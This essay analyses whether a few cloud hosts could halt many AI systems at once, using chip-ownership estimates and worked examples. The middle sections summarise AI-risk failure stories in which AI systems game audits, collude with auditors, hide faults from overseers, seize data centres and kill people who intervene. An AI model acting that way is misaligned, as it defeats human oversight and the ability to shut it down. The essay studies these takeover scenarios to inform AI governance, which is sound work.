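# Concentrated cloud computing as a point of control over many AI systems

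## The question: many AI systems, few hosts

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over a network. Customers pay for time on machines in a provider's data centre, and the provider buys, powers and maintains the machines. Artificial intelligence relies on this business more than most software does, because the largest AI models need huge numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of companies own most of them.

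Accounts of how AI could go badly wrong often describe a world with many AI systems under different owners, where nobody can stop them all. If most of those systems run in the same few companies' data centres, someone may be able to stop them. The concentration may also, or instead, mean that a failure in those data centres would take them down together.

### From a customer's question to a chip

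An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training is the process that sets them. The main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Inference is running the trained model to produce answers or actions, and it happens every time anyone uses the model. A ban on training would leave every existing model running, so a halt, meaning deliberately stopping many AI systems at once, has to stop inference.

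Much of that inference now serves AI agents, which are models equipped to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) divides an agent into layers: the hardware, the model with the software that breaks a goal into steps, a memory, and the connections through which the agent acts on other systems. These layers can be in different places. An agent can run from an ordinary laptop if its model is hosted elsewhere, and each step of its reasoning then requires a new call to the model's provider. If those calls are cut off, the agent cannot decide what to do next, although a program it has already started may keep running.

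A customer writes to a shop to ask where a parcel is, and the shop answers using Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom. Intercom's product is the application. It gathers the relevant help pages and the conversation so far, and sends them to a model with the question. *Intercom AI Products* (Sher) lists several places where that model may run. One is Bedrock, which runs Anthropic's models and belongs to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). In that case Anthropic is the developer, the company that trains the model and decides who may use it. AWS is the host, the company that operates the computers on which the model runs, whoever made it. The model's reply goes back through Intercom to the customer, who probably noticed only the shop, although Intercom, AWS and Anthropic were also involved.

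Further down the supply chain, Nvidia designs many of the chips in AI data centres, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that chip factories need. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) describes TSMC and ASML as specialists that supply critical inputs without necessarily moving into cloud services or models. Either could be a chokepoint, a place in a supply network where a few actors can stop a flow on which many others depend. But they control only the supply of new chips, so if a manufacturer stops shipping, AI grows more slowly while the chips already installed keep running. A host can already turn off a working machine. Engineers have proposed building off-switches into the chips themselves, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates these as still largely theoretical.

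A cloud provider controls its customers' machines through the control plane, the software and credentials used to start, stop and configure them. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* distinguishes this from the data plane, which does the actual work. For example, the control plane launches a new machine, which is part of the data plane once it is running. AWS separates the two so that a fault in the control plane doesn't have to stop the data plane. The control plane is also more complicated and more likely to fail. If it does, thousands of models can keep answering questions while nobody can start a new machine or use the ordinary commands to stop an existing one. A working control plane can also be misused, because whoever holds the credentials can switch off machines that have nothing wrong with them.

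Developers accept this dependence mostly for financial reasons. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points to the large upfront cost of AI data centres and to economies of scale, which make renting attractive even to rich companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they use. They rent mainly from the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), though Meta does not run a cloud business.

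One company can be both a host and a developer. Google trains its Gemini models, runs them on its own machines and rents other machines to Anthropic. A developer may also use many hosts. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, updated in July 2026, names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and Cerebras as suppliers of cloud infrastructure.

Companies in the chain can also supply each other. OpenAI's list includes Intercom, which handles some of OpenAI's customer support, and Intercom's *Subprocessors List* (2026) includes OpenAI, which does some of Intercom's AI processing. Both lists include Amazon. Even if the shop's parcel question goes to an OpenAI model instead of one on Bedrock, the shop still depends on Amazon, because AWS hosts and stores Intercom's customer data.

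### Fifty firms, ten models, three hosts

In a hypothetical case, fifty firms each run their business through an AI agent. They have chosen from ten models, each made by a different developer and used by five firms. Three hosts own the machines that run all ten models.

| Host | Models it runs | Firms that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 25 |
| B | 3 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 10 |

Someone who wants to stop all fifty agents would need the agreement of fifty firms, ten developers, or three hosts. Host A alone can stop half the agents. For its 25 firms, A is also a single point of failure, a component whose loss or capture disables everything that depends on it.

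Sharing hosts makes failures cluster, though it does not make any one firm's service less reliable. Suppose each host fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the others. Whether its host is shared or a private one of the same quality, a given firm loses its agent on one day in a hundred, and the fifty firms together lose the same number of working days a year on average. With fifty private hosts, half the firms would in practice never be down at once, but with three shared hosts this happens about every hundred days, whenever A fails. All three shared hosts would fail together on one day in a million, or more often if they share software, suppliers or a power grid, as real hosts may.

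Small changes to the example change the numbers substantially. If two of A's five models also run at B, and B has enough spare capacity, a failure at A stops fifteen firms, because ten can move. The backup also makes a deliberate stop harder, since A can no longer shut down those two models on its own. Gambacorta and Shreeti's *Unpacking the AI supply chain* lists fees for taking data out of a cloud and proprietary software among the barriers to switching. In the original arrangement, if ten of the firms served by B and C use an application that keeps its customer records at A, then A can stop 35 firms, although the table does not show this dependence.

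Counting separate systems, such as the fifty agents, can therefore mislead. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make the same point about safeguards in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure, so their number is less informative than what they depend on.

### Why many owners look hard to stop

Accounts of AI catastrophe that focus on the danger of many owners usually assume a multipolar world, where several independent actors hold advanced AI and none dominates. The term is common in writing on AI risk. *Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry by Raemon and Dakara in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, defines such a scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, and traces the term to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The opposite is a unipolar world, where one actor dominates.

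An advantage of having many AI systems under different owners is that no single company, government or machine can control everyone else. But if the systems are collectively heading toward harm, no owner can stop them all, because each controls only its own. An owner that shuts down alone loses business to rivals, and the harmful process continues without it. Several failure stories, the scenarios researchers write to test assumptions about how AI might disempower or kill humanity, depend on this difficulty. Sienicki and Sienicki add that the danger may come from the interaction of many components, so shutting one down helps only if the others depend on it or someone can interrupt them too.

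Shared hosting affects that last condition. The fifty agents in the example may belong to owners with no commercial ties to one another and still all depend on three hosts. An account that looks only at who owns the systems, and not at who controls the machines they run on, will overestimate how many parties have to cooperate to stop them.

Concentrated hosting could give society a way to halt many AI systems at once, but it also creates a risk that they fail together. Heim and colleagues proposed that hosts act as "enforcers" of AI rules, with powers that would include disabling an AI system whose activity had become uncontrollable. They also ask hosts to guard against attacks on widely used models that could shut down dozens of critical services nationwide. An accident could have the same effect, as could a government that seized the data centres. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) write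 in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that where a few actors control a flow, the structure can amplify a local shock into a system-wide one.

The two readings describe the same physical fact. A company cannot easily build a switch that reaches half the economy's AI and ensure that only wise people will trigger it, and only for good reasons. So the useful question is how well the hosts' switch works in practice, case by case.

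### Four tests of a switch

A host's power to stop AI depends on its reach, who has authority to use it, its precision and its cost. These four tests overlap with the questions Sienicki and Sienicki ask of any shutdown plan: what to stop, who can authorise it, how the other components will respond, and which functions have to continue by other means. They also discuss at length how anyone would recognise the danger in time. The four tests don't cover that problem, because they apply once someone already wants to stop the AI.

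Reach is the share of the relevant activity that the switch covers. Suppose five of the fifty firms download an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone with enough hardware can run, and install it on their own machines. The three hosts acting together can now stop 45 of the fifty agents. Whether that is enough depends on what the other five are doing, and a host's share of the world's chips is a poor guide to whether it is enough. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward while they are contained in data centres, but much more difficult once they have spread widely to other computers, such as personal ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that a customer whose host cuts it off can move to a host in a country with looser rules.

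Being able to stop a machine is different from having the authority to, which depends on who may use the switch and who else must agree. A host can suspend an account under its contract, a developer can withdraw its model, and a government may be able to order either of them to act. In the example, a complete stop needs all three hosts, and may need two governments if C is in another country. If C refuses, its ten firms keep working while their competitors are idle. This is the multipolar problem again, but three parties can reach agreement much more easily than fifty. Intruders and accidents can trigger the switch without anyone's permission, so it may go off quickly even if authorized use is slow.

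Precision is the ability to stop some systems without stopping others. *Beyond Training* (2026) sets out four options, from mild to drastic: slow a user's access, suspend one customer, retire one version of a model, or shut down the whole platform. At host A, these might slow service for one firm, cut off one firm, cut off the five firms that use one model, or cut off all 25. To use the more precise options, the host has to know which customer is dangerous. Hosts see billing records and basic technical data about how customers use their hardware. Heim and colleagues thought that this would probably be enough to tell a large training run from inference, but that finer details would require access to the customer's own code and data. A host may therefore know that a machine is running a model without knowing whether the model is scheduling a hospital's operations or hacking its computers.

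Whether society can bear a halt depends partly on how long it lasts. A shop that uses an AI agent to answer its letters can answer them itself for an afternoon, but after a month without the agent it may have no customers left. It also depends on how much people have come to rely on the systems. Sienicki and Sienicki describe organisations that keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, yet find it harder and harder to do so because they have no workable alternative. Fallbacks reduce the harm only if they survive the same halt. A firm at host A that keeps a backup at host B is well protected if A fails, but not if all three hosts are halted. For that it would need staff who remember how to do the work, or machines of its own. If those machines run AI, halting the hosts would no longer stop all of the firm's AI activity.

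## What stories of multipolar failure say about stopping the AI economy

In stories of multipolar failure, where AI systems have many owners, people usually notice the danger at some point, but the AI economy keeps running. In some stories they cannot get past its defences, and in others they could shut it down, but doing so would cause civil war or hunger, or weaken their country against a rival. The stories describe these obstacles at length but hardly mention who operates the computers.

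### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch told several versions of one such story. In version 1a, competing companies sell "management assistant" software that reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Firms that don't automate lose ground to those that do, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

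The most automated firms deliver and negotiate faster than others, and they begin to trade mainly with one another. These firms include suppliers of materials, builders, utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything. Critch calls this network a production web, and it needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these firms.

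Oversight of the companies fails. They pay each other in digital currencies, which leave auditors no useful trail. Their boards cannot tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Competition law does not restrain the companies because it depends on harm to consumers, who are enjoying plentiful cheap goods. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are working against human survival, their facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

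That phrase combines three largely unrelated obstacles. Pervasive facilities are in too many places to shut down. Well-defended ones can resist force. If people depend on the facilities for basic needs, a successful shutdown would hurt the people who ordered it.

In version 1c, the institutions resist more. Some banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or fall behind. Some people then ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments see no way to do it without a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them, so they do nothing. This differs from 1a, where it is unclear whether people would accept the consequences of a shutdown.

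Version 1d follows the same course in little more than a year. A company launches a digital currency, together with free software for building decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which are run by a program. Dozens exist by day 60, and most soon buy computing resources from human companies to improve their bargaining methods. Within six months, before governments have coordinated any response, several DAOs have hired mining and construction firms to start work on large, defended facilities. One wealthy DAO gives away houses, at first 10,000 a day, and the public is delighted. In the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories, each of which takes about six hours to assemble. The DAOs fortify these factories well too, but against one another, and humans are shut out as a side effect.

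Two years later Critch retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) and changed the ending. They still write that people are "unable" to stop the companies, yet humanity then has to decide when and how to stop them physically. In the best case somebody organises a shutdown, and decades of economic dislocation and deprivation follow, possibly with famine. In the worst case there is a war, or humanity dies before it can organise a response. "Unable" seems to mean that stopping the companies would do more harm than anyone would willingly accept.

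### Why shutting down one company changes little

Critch varied the details of his stories to show how little they matter. He calls the pattern they share a robust agent-agnostic process, and illustrates it with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up.

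In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, and it continues whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether companies bypass the banks or the banks automate. Critch concludes that shutting down "this or that" company will not be enough. It could even be harder than changing the structure around the company, just as it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than one member. He would rather reduce the pressure itself and build ways for firms to cooperate. A reader commented on the post that the story overstates the pressure, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. That would slow the process but might not change its outcome.

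Although a cloud host is itself a company, closing one differs from stopping a single AI company because it stops every company that runs its systems there, including any that would have taken the leader's place. Those companies will still have the same incentives and will look for another host. Whether Critch's conclusion applies to hosts therefore depends on how many other hosts there are and how long it takes to build a new one.

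### A shutdown that stays possible for a while

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, people keep the ability to stop the AI economy for much longer but never use it. AI systems run factories and shipping, invest money, design drones and commission giant computing clusters, which robots build. People soon cannot judge the systems' plans, so they judge the results, such as whether a fund pays out or cities survive war games. Whenever an AI system games a measure, people add another check. After one factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter with no real revenue, people impose a heavy penalty for reports that turn out to be false. The systems gradually learn to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong. The "outer" in the title means that the fault lies in the goal people set in training.

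Partway through the story, people could still shut everything down, or leave the new factories idle while experts work out what the factories do. But a country that did so alone would be "resigning [itself] to military irrelevance", and AI systems supply good forecasts of what would happen if the United States stopped and China did not. Life is also getting better, with beautiful new homes and useful products, and nobody can point to a definite harm. Later, AI systems maintain the cameras, the accounts and the police work, and people can no longer tell serious warnings from bogus ones. At the end, machines disable the sensors, seize the data centres, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

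A cloud host may be able to cut off its customers in an afternoon, but that ability would not by itself solve either of Christiano's problems, because someone has to want the host to use it. In his story, the people who could give the order fear a rival country more than they fear their own factories, and by the time the factories are the greater danger, nobody can demonstrate it.

### Dependence that runs one way

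In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument that does not depend on AI systems plotting or even seeking power. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because, until now, these institutions could not function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay for labour and about 70% is consumer spending. If AI does the work, institutions will need people less and less and lose the second reason to serve them, even though people will still need what institutions provide.

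A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to want a halt, because switching off the AI would cut off its own income. It also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Sharing the profits with the public helps only partly. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens would then depend on the state for their income, which gives the state power over them.

They consider limits on AI, including compulsory human oversight, restrictions on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue. They expect these to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind the others. They write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

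*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, is more hopeful. It argues that a small number of companies and countries lead in AI, perhaps dozens of people control them, and they deal with one another repeatedly, all of which makes cooperation easier. The process is also slow enough for them to respond to problems as they appear. The critique then presents the strongest opposing case it can, with about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms adapting the models. Agreement looks much harder in this scenario. But the count covers only developers and governments, and the 20 developers may rent their machines from far fewer hosts. Shared hosting therefore supports the more hopeful view even in this scenario.

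One commenter replying to the critique questioned whether the people formally in charge have real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their powers through war and revolution, not quietly. Like the king, the chief executive of a hosting company may have only formal power, and could order a halt but find that AI systems run the company so completely that the order has no effect.

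### The argument in premises

The companies in these stories consist largely of software, which has to run somewhere. In versions 1a to 1c, Critch does not say where. In 1d, the DAOs buy computing from human companies, and he doesn't return to the subject. Christiano mentions who builds the clusters and who seizes the data centres, but not who operates them in between. Kulveit and colleagues mention computing infrastructure only in passing, as something an economy without people might pour its resources into.

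Put together, the stories suggest an argument that nobody could shut the AI economy down:

1. Many separately owned AI firms cause the harm together, and if one stops, others take over its business.
2. Ending the harm therefore requires stopping most of the firms at about the same time.
3. The only way to stop most of the firms is to persuade or overpower their many owners.
4. The owners will not agree to stop, because whoever stops first loses business or, if it is a state, military standing.
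5. Nobody will overpower them, because the firms are well-defended and people depend on what they supply.
6. So the firms keep running.

Premise 3, which the stories rely on but never state, is false if most of the firms share a few hosts. A host can stop a firm's software without asking the owner or going near the firm's buildings. Guards around a factory are of little use if the program that directs it runs in somebody else's data centre, although the machinery may keep running until it needs a new decision. This greatly weakens the "well-defended" part of premise 5.

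Premises 1 and 2 still hold. The concerns behind premises 4 and 5 also return in a new form, because the hosts may be unwilling to act and people may be unable to bear the result. This leads to four replies in defense of the no-shutdown argument. The strength of each reply depends on whether automated firms still rent their computing or own enough machines to do without hosts.

| Reply | While the firms rent | Once they run their own machines |
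|---|---|---|
| Hosts compete too, so they will not act | Weak within one country, strong between rival ones | Irrelevant, as the firms need no host |
| Another host will take over | Fails in most cases, with two exceptions | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
| People depend on the firms | Succeeds, and gets stronger | Succeeds |
| The chokepoint will expire | A reason to act early | Succeeds |

### Would the hosts act, and could others replace them?

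A host earns its money from the firms it would have to cut off. In the earlier example of fifty firms, if host A shuts down alone, it loses 25 customers, and B and C would want them. The three hosts therefore face the same competitive pressure that premise 4 describes among the fifty firms.

The argument that rivals would take over from any company that stopped is weaker for cloud hosting, because rivals need spare physical machines to take on more customers. Suppose host A stops serving its 25 customers, hosts B and C together serve another 25, and every customer needs the same amount of computing. If B and C have a fifth more capacity than their own customers use, they can take on five of A's customers, and the other twenty stay off. A host that ignores an order to halt is also easy to catch. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, cites earlier research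 which found computing unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny access to it. A government could therefore order all the hosts in its country to stop and check that they had.

The reply is much stronger between countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI. These are only two governments, but they are the two Christiano had in mind, and they may be the least able to trust each other.

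The second reply is that some other company will take over the hosting. Adding capacity takes years, because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that manufacturers cannot quickly approve alternative suppliers when something disrupts chip supplies, and that the electricity grid cannot quickly connect new data-centre supply. Few countries have spare machines, since most reach advanced AI through foreign cloud services. Critch's process can replace a participant only if there are candidates for its job, and there are few candidates to take over hosting.

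There are two faster ways round a halt. If AI firms found a way to halve the computing they use, B and C's machines, which had room for thirty firms, would have room for sixty. A's shutdown would then fail without anyone building anything, though a halt by all three hosts would still work. The stopped machines could also be restarted, if a board dismissed the executive who ordered the halt or a government seized the data centre. Only the operator would change, as one would expect in an agent-agnostic process, and this could take only days. A lasting halt therefore has to bind whoever controls the machines next, which is a problem for any plan to stop AI deliberately.

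### What a switch cannot do about dependence

Critch and Russell compare a society that relies on AI to certain ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the tree that feeds them. Shared hosting doesn't reduce this dependence. If the same three hosts run the software for food deliveries, hospitals and the harmful firms, halting everything on those hosts also stops the software that food deliveries and hospitals rely on.

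Because cloud computing is concentrated, the governments in version 1c would no longer need to defeat the companies by force. They could order the hosts to cut the companies off. They would still face the citizens who depend on the companies, and those citizens would be right to be afraid. The reply from dependence therefore shows that a long, complete halt would be terrible, but not that a halt is impossible. It is weaker against a halt that is short or that spares essential services.

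Early in the production web story, people could switch the AI off with little disruption, because human workers still know their jobs and other suppliers still exist. But the companies are popular at that stage, and the only case for shutting them down is an argument that they will become dangerous. By the time people are certain of the danger, they depend on the companies for survival, and a shutdown would do the most harm.

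Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of permanent disempowerment suggests a way to judge how serious the dependence has become. Handing decisions to AI meets the definition only when people have lost their influence for good and have no realistic means of restoring it. A halt that people could survive would be a means of restoring it, so maintaining human skills and separate suppliers would keep the switch useful as well as provide a backup.

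### When the chokepoint expires

The last reply is that the hosts have this power now but will not keep it. The production web includes builders, utilities and versatile manufacturers, so it could presumably build data centres. In Christiano's story, robots are building computing clusters while people can still follow events. Once automated firms have enough machines of their own, a host would achieve little by cutting them off.

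Nobody has forecast that date directly, but there are forecasts of a later one. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, described "self-sufficient AI" in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as AI systems with the chips, power plants, factories and robots to go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thought such systems might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

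The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he put the chance of AI no longer needing humans within twenty years at less than 10%, and his median estimate was fifty years. He argued that robots have nothing like the human hand and break down too often. Even with a good prototype, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to produce hundreds of millions of robots. Chip factories also rely on know-how that isn't in any textbook, and he said that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories running again. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

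The hosts' power could end long before either date. A host can no longer shut a firm down once the firm can move its software to its own data centre, even if it bought every chip from Nvidia and human electricians look after the building. Chip makers could still stop the firm from growing, and the electricians could still walk out. Cotra suggested that an otherwise automated economy might need only thousands of such workers, while Lee thought it could need tens of millions, because a mine in Chile needs somebody in Chile to do the jobs its robots can't. Either way, people would keep some power to stop the machines after the hosts had lost theirs. But a strike by scattered workers takes far more organising than an order to three companies, and the AI systems might bribe or threaten the workers.

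Control could also pass to AI without anyone building a new data centre. Cotra expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate themselves as soon as AI can do the work. If hosts do the same, AI systems will operate the control plane. The off switch would still exist, but the people entitled to use it would have to go through the systems they might want to stop. Tracking chip ownership would not reveal this shift, because the owners would stay the same.

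After the expiry date, premise 3 is true again. Stopping the AI economy would mean dealing with each owner or site, and the well-defended facilities of version 1a would now include the computers. The stories differ on how long people have before that date. In 1d the DAOs go from renting computing to starting their own defended sites within about six months, whereas Christiano centres his story on a transition of roughly three years and thinks thirty is possible. The first sign might look like ordinary business news about AI companies moving from rented machines to their own.

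## Who owns and operates the chips

Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, but they don't necessarily run nearly all of its AI. The best available figures count chips, and many of those chips are used for something other than running the models in the failure scenarios. The company that owns a chip may also not be the one that can switch it off. The claim that a few hosts could stop AI is strongest for the most capable models, because their developers rent from a handful of companies or belong to one of the big owners.

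### The 71% figure

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had roughly a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs, the chips Google designs itself, account for almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents.

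Chips differ so much in speed that Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. It divides the number of simple arithmetic operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Companies rarely say how many chips they have bought, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer has sold, mostly from reported revenue, and then divides them among the buyers. Nvidia has said that its five biggest cloud and data-centre customers supplied slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending January 2026, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share of earlier sales. Epoch AI adjusts the analysts' estimates when other evidence conflicts with them. For example, analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre sales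 in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13%.

By this method, the five companies hold around 60% of Nvidia's capacity. Their share of all AI chips is higher because Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google and all of Amazon's own chips to Amazon.

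I would not lean on the last digit of the 71%.

Epoch AI first estimated the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. A later revision shifted the estimates by several percentage points but left the upward trend largely unchanged. The estimates count a chip when its maker records the sale, which can be months before the chip is installed, and they omit the relatively few chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

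A bigger problem is that the newest ownership figures describe the end of 2025, when the world's AI companies had bought chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, about a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. Some of 2026's TPUs were due to go to Anthropic, so the five companies' share may have risen or fallen since.

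### How much of the capacity runs leading models

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separately estimates chip use by five leading developers at the end of 2025, giving each estimate a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The estimates include research and training as well as inference.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
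| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The evidence behind the rows varies in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its computing drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that power into a number of chips, based on the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the power-based estimate. Anthropic's row rests mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI, its rival, guessed that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company says how it divides its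 chips between its AI lab and other uses.

No newer quarter is available, since Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* still listed September 9 as the latest update to these estimates in late November 2026. More recent spending figures suggest that the table is badly out of date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Anthropic's spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

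The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if new chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. The five developers would have used 38% of the total in the first case and 51% in the second. Before it published the table, Epoch AI judged that they probably used less than half.

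The other half or more has many uses. Smaller developers use some of it, and some runs open-weight models. Much of it runs the recommendation systems that select which posts and advertisements people see. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta divided its chips about equally between these systems and advanced AI. Other chips are used for image generation, biology and robotics.

The leading developers do not use all their capacity for inference. OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between inference and research in 2025, and most of Anthropic's computing budget went to research and training. If the five developers used half their capacity for inference, that would be about 3 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of the 16 million. If a government switched off every AI chip to stop these models, most of the chips it switched off would be doing other work, including running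 the advertising systems whose revenue pays for many of them.

H100-equivalents are also only a rough measure of how much inference a chip can do. Answering a long series of questions depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, which the unit doesn't measure. Epoch AI says its conversions are most accurate for training. By its separate measure of the inference that agents need, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold in H100-equivalents. A company with the newest chips may therefore have a much larger share of the world's inference capacity than of its H100-equivalents.

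The premise that a few companies host nearly all inference is unproven. The five companies' share of inference could be lower than 71%, since that figure includes chips that run no inference, or higher, since the companies also operate some chips that others own.

The leading developers' share may grow. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI computing capacity and quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Stopping those two developers would then stop most of the world's AI computing, whoever owned the machines.

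### Owner, operator, tenant and developer

The owner, which bought the chips, and the tenant, which rents time on them, may have some control over a running model, in addition to its developer and its host (or operator). One company often has several of these roles, and the combinations vary between data centres.

| Example | Chip owner | Host | Tenant | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing at Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI | OpenAI |
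| Anthropic's computing at Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceX | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI models that Microsoft sells | Microsoft, or a firm it rents from | Microsoft | None | OpenAI |
| Gemini on Google's machines | Google | Google | None | Google |

OpenAI and Anthropic rented virtually all their computing capacity at the end of 2025. At Abilene, Oracle supplies the chips that OpenAI uses, but Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site. Oracle could cut OpenAI off through its control plane. Whoever runs the building could presumably also do so by cutting the power, which would stop every machine on that circuit. OpenAI can stop its own models there but has no control over Oracle's other customers.

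SpaceX's AI division competes with Anthropic, but SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second data centre. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. SpaceX could cut off a rival's access, but it would lose a lot of revenue and probably the trust of its other tenants. Anthropic would still have its machines at Amazon and Google, so SpaceX alone could not stop Anthropic's models from running.

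Using several hosts protects a developer less if one site holds much of its capacity. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s, roughly two-fifths of the median estimate of all the computing capacity Anthropic used. A fire or power failure there would have hurt Anthropic far more than someone looking only at its list of suppliers would expect.

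Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI is different because Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and sells access to its own customers. This may take up to about 435,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's own fleet. Historically, OpenAI did not pay for these machines and received 20% of the revenue, but it has received none since the companies renegotiated in April 2026. If OpenAI shut down every machine it rents, Microsoft's copies could still answer questions. OpenAI might have a contractual right to withdraw the models, but Microsoft would have to carry out the withdrawal.

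Anthropic's models also run on services that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell. Anthropic pays for that computing and counts the sales as its own. Epoch AI estimates that this computing made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025. It warns that a developer may lack operational control of the machines in such arrangements, even though it pays for them.

Cloud companies sometimes rent out capacity that they rent from another company. Microsoft, for example, gets some of its capacity from neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Either Microsoft or the neocloud could cut off a customer using that capacity, and the customer may know only about Microsoft. Meta owns about a tenth of the world's AI capacity but has no cloud business, so its chips let it shut off its own AI and almost nobody else's.

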